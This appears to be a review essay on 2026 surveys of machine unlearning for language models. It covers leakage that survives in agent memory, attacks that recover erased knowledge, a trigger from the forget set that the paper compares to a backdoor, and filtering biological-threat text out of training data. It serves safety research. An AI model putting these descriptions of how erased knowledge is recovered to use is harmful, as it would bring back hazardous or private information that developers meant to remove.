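*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to 25 August 2026 and differs most from the earlier surveys. (Xu did not write the 2024 survey with a similar title.) Many language models now work as agents, which look up documents, store memories and use other software. Changing a model's weights to remove information does not delete copies of it in the agent's stored memories. The earlier surveys of language models paid little attention to this problem.

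Xu and colleagues compare studies by asking five questions:

1. What should the system forget, and what should it keep?
2. Which parts of the system does the request cover?
3. Where in those parts could the information be?
4. What does the method change?
5. What do the tests establish?

One study they review shows why the third question matters. Researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories, then deleted the original records but left the system's summaries in place. The leakage score was still 0.20 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the summaries cut these scores to about 0.1, and a full purge reduced them to zero.

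Another study deleted medical information from both a model's weights and its stored memory. The memory no longer returned any of the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions it was meant to forget, so testing only the memory would have wrongly suggested that the deletion had worked.

Xu and colleagues record which kinds of test each study ran, rather than rating how well each method works as low, medium or high. They find that most of the studies they examine test forgetting and utility, but few check again after later updates or look for copies elsewhere in the system. They also warn that differences in targets, models, access and test procedures limit any ranking of methods. These findings are less convenient than a table of ratings, but less likely to go out of date when someone publishes a better attack.

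The surveys' way of organizing the field changed quickly. *Unlearning survey* (2026), apparently a March draft of the same work, separates forgetting for safety from "functional forgetting", which is meant to help a model learn or researchers study it. By September, that distinction took up only part of a chapter on applications. The change is not a serious failing, since groupings are choices about presentation, but it is a reason not to treat any one grouping as settled.

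### The problems that remained

New methods have not removed the trade-off with utility. *AGTAO* (2026) still presents robust erasure and utility as competing goals. Its method trains the model against simulated attempts to recover erased knowledge from the model's activations. Liu and colleagues proposed something close to this in February 2024, when they wrote that the idea had received little attention, and their proposal has held up better than their hopes for localization.

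*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, a 2026 journal paper, describes a failure that average scores can miss. A single word from the forget set, placed in a harmless question, can make an unlearned model misbehave. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. The comparison complicates an earlier suggestion by Liu and colleagues that unlearning could be used as a defence against backdoors.

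The scope of unlearning is no clearer. *Unlearning in LLMs* gives the example of Botox: questions about treating migraines with it are ordinary medicine, but the toxin is also relevant to weapons. Existing methods often did much worse when the BLUR benchmark mixed material to forget with material to keep, and simple baselines sometimes beat sophisticated methods. Lizzo and Heck also report that unlearning something in one language generally doesn't remove it in others, which Liu and colleagues had warned about 23 months earlier in the first version of their paper.

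Yoon and colleagues argued in June 2026 that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

Harder tests are also still needed, but the advice has become more exact. In 2024 the main worry was that weak tests would miss knowledge that survived unlearning. Xu and colleagues also want testers to rule out false positives by running the same attack on a model without the knowledge. They want each attack to start from a fresh copy of the unlearned model, because retraining it for one test could change the result of the next.

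### Is unlearning available as a service?

Ren and colleagues present unlearning as a public service. Users who suspect that a developer trained on their data send a request, and the developer unlearns the data and releases an updated model. This was hypothetical in 2025, and the examples in the 2026 surveys don't show that it has become routine.

The closest case to unlearning on request that Shankar and colleagues describe is from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT and OpenAI responded by giving users ways to request erasure. They connect this to unlearning obligations, but a company can accept an erasure request by deleting an account's records or blocking certain answers, without changing the model's weights. Xu and colleagues add that the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and that OpenAI later got the decision overturned in court. These cases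 show that developers face legal pressure, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone unlearns from a commercial model on request.

### Filtering the data before training

The surveys also assume that developers have to act after training because they can't afford to retrain. Li and colleagues, for example, call retraining impractical. That is still a good argument when a deletion request arrives for a finished model, but it is much weaker for hazardous knowledge, because developers often know before training which topics worry them.

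O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this alternative in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025. (Stephen Casper also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' survey.) They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers found this resistance to be more than ten times that of existing methods applied after training. This makes sense because an attacker has to teach such a model the material instead of recovering what it learned earlier.

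Filtering also has limits. It can't help with models that have already been trained, and the developer must choose which topics to filter in advance. A filter can also miss relevant documents or discard useful ones. The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so the developer of an agent would also have to control what it can look up.

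For a company about to train a new model, filtering the training data is affordable and has better evidence of robustness than the fine-tuning methods that take up most of the surveys. That evidence came out two months after Ren and colleagues' survey and two months before Qiu and colleagues'. Unlearning after training remains the practical choice for personal data and copyright claims that surface later, but the surveys' cost argument no longer justifies it as the default for hazardous knowledge.
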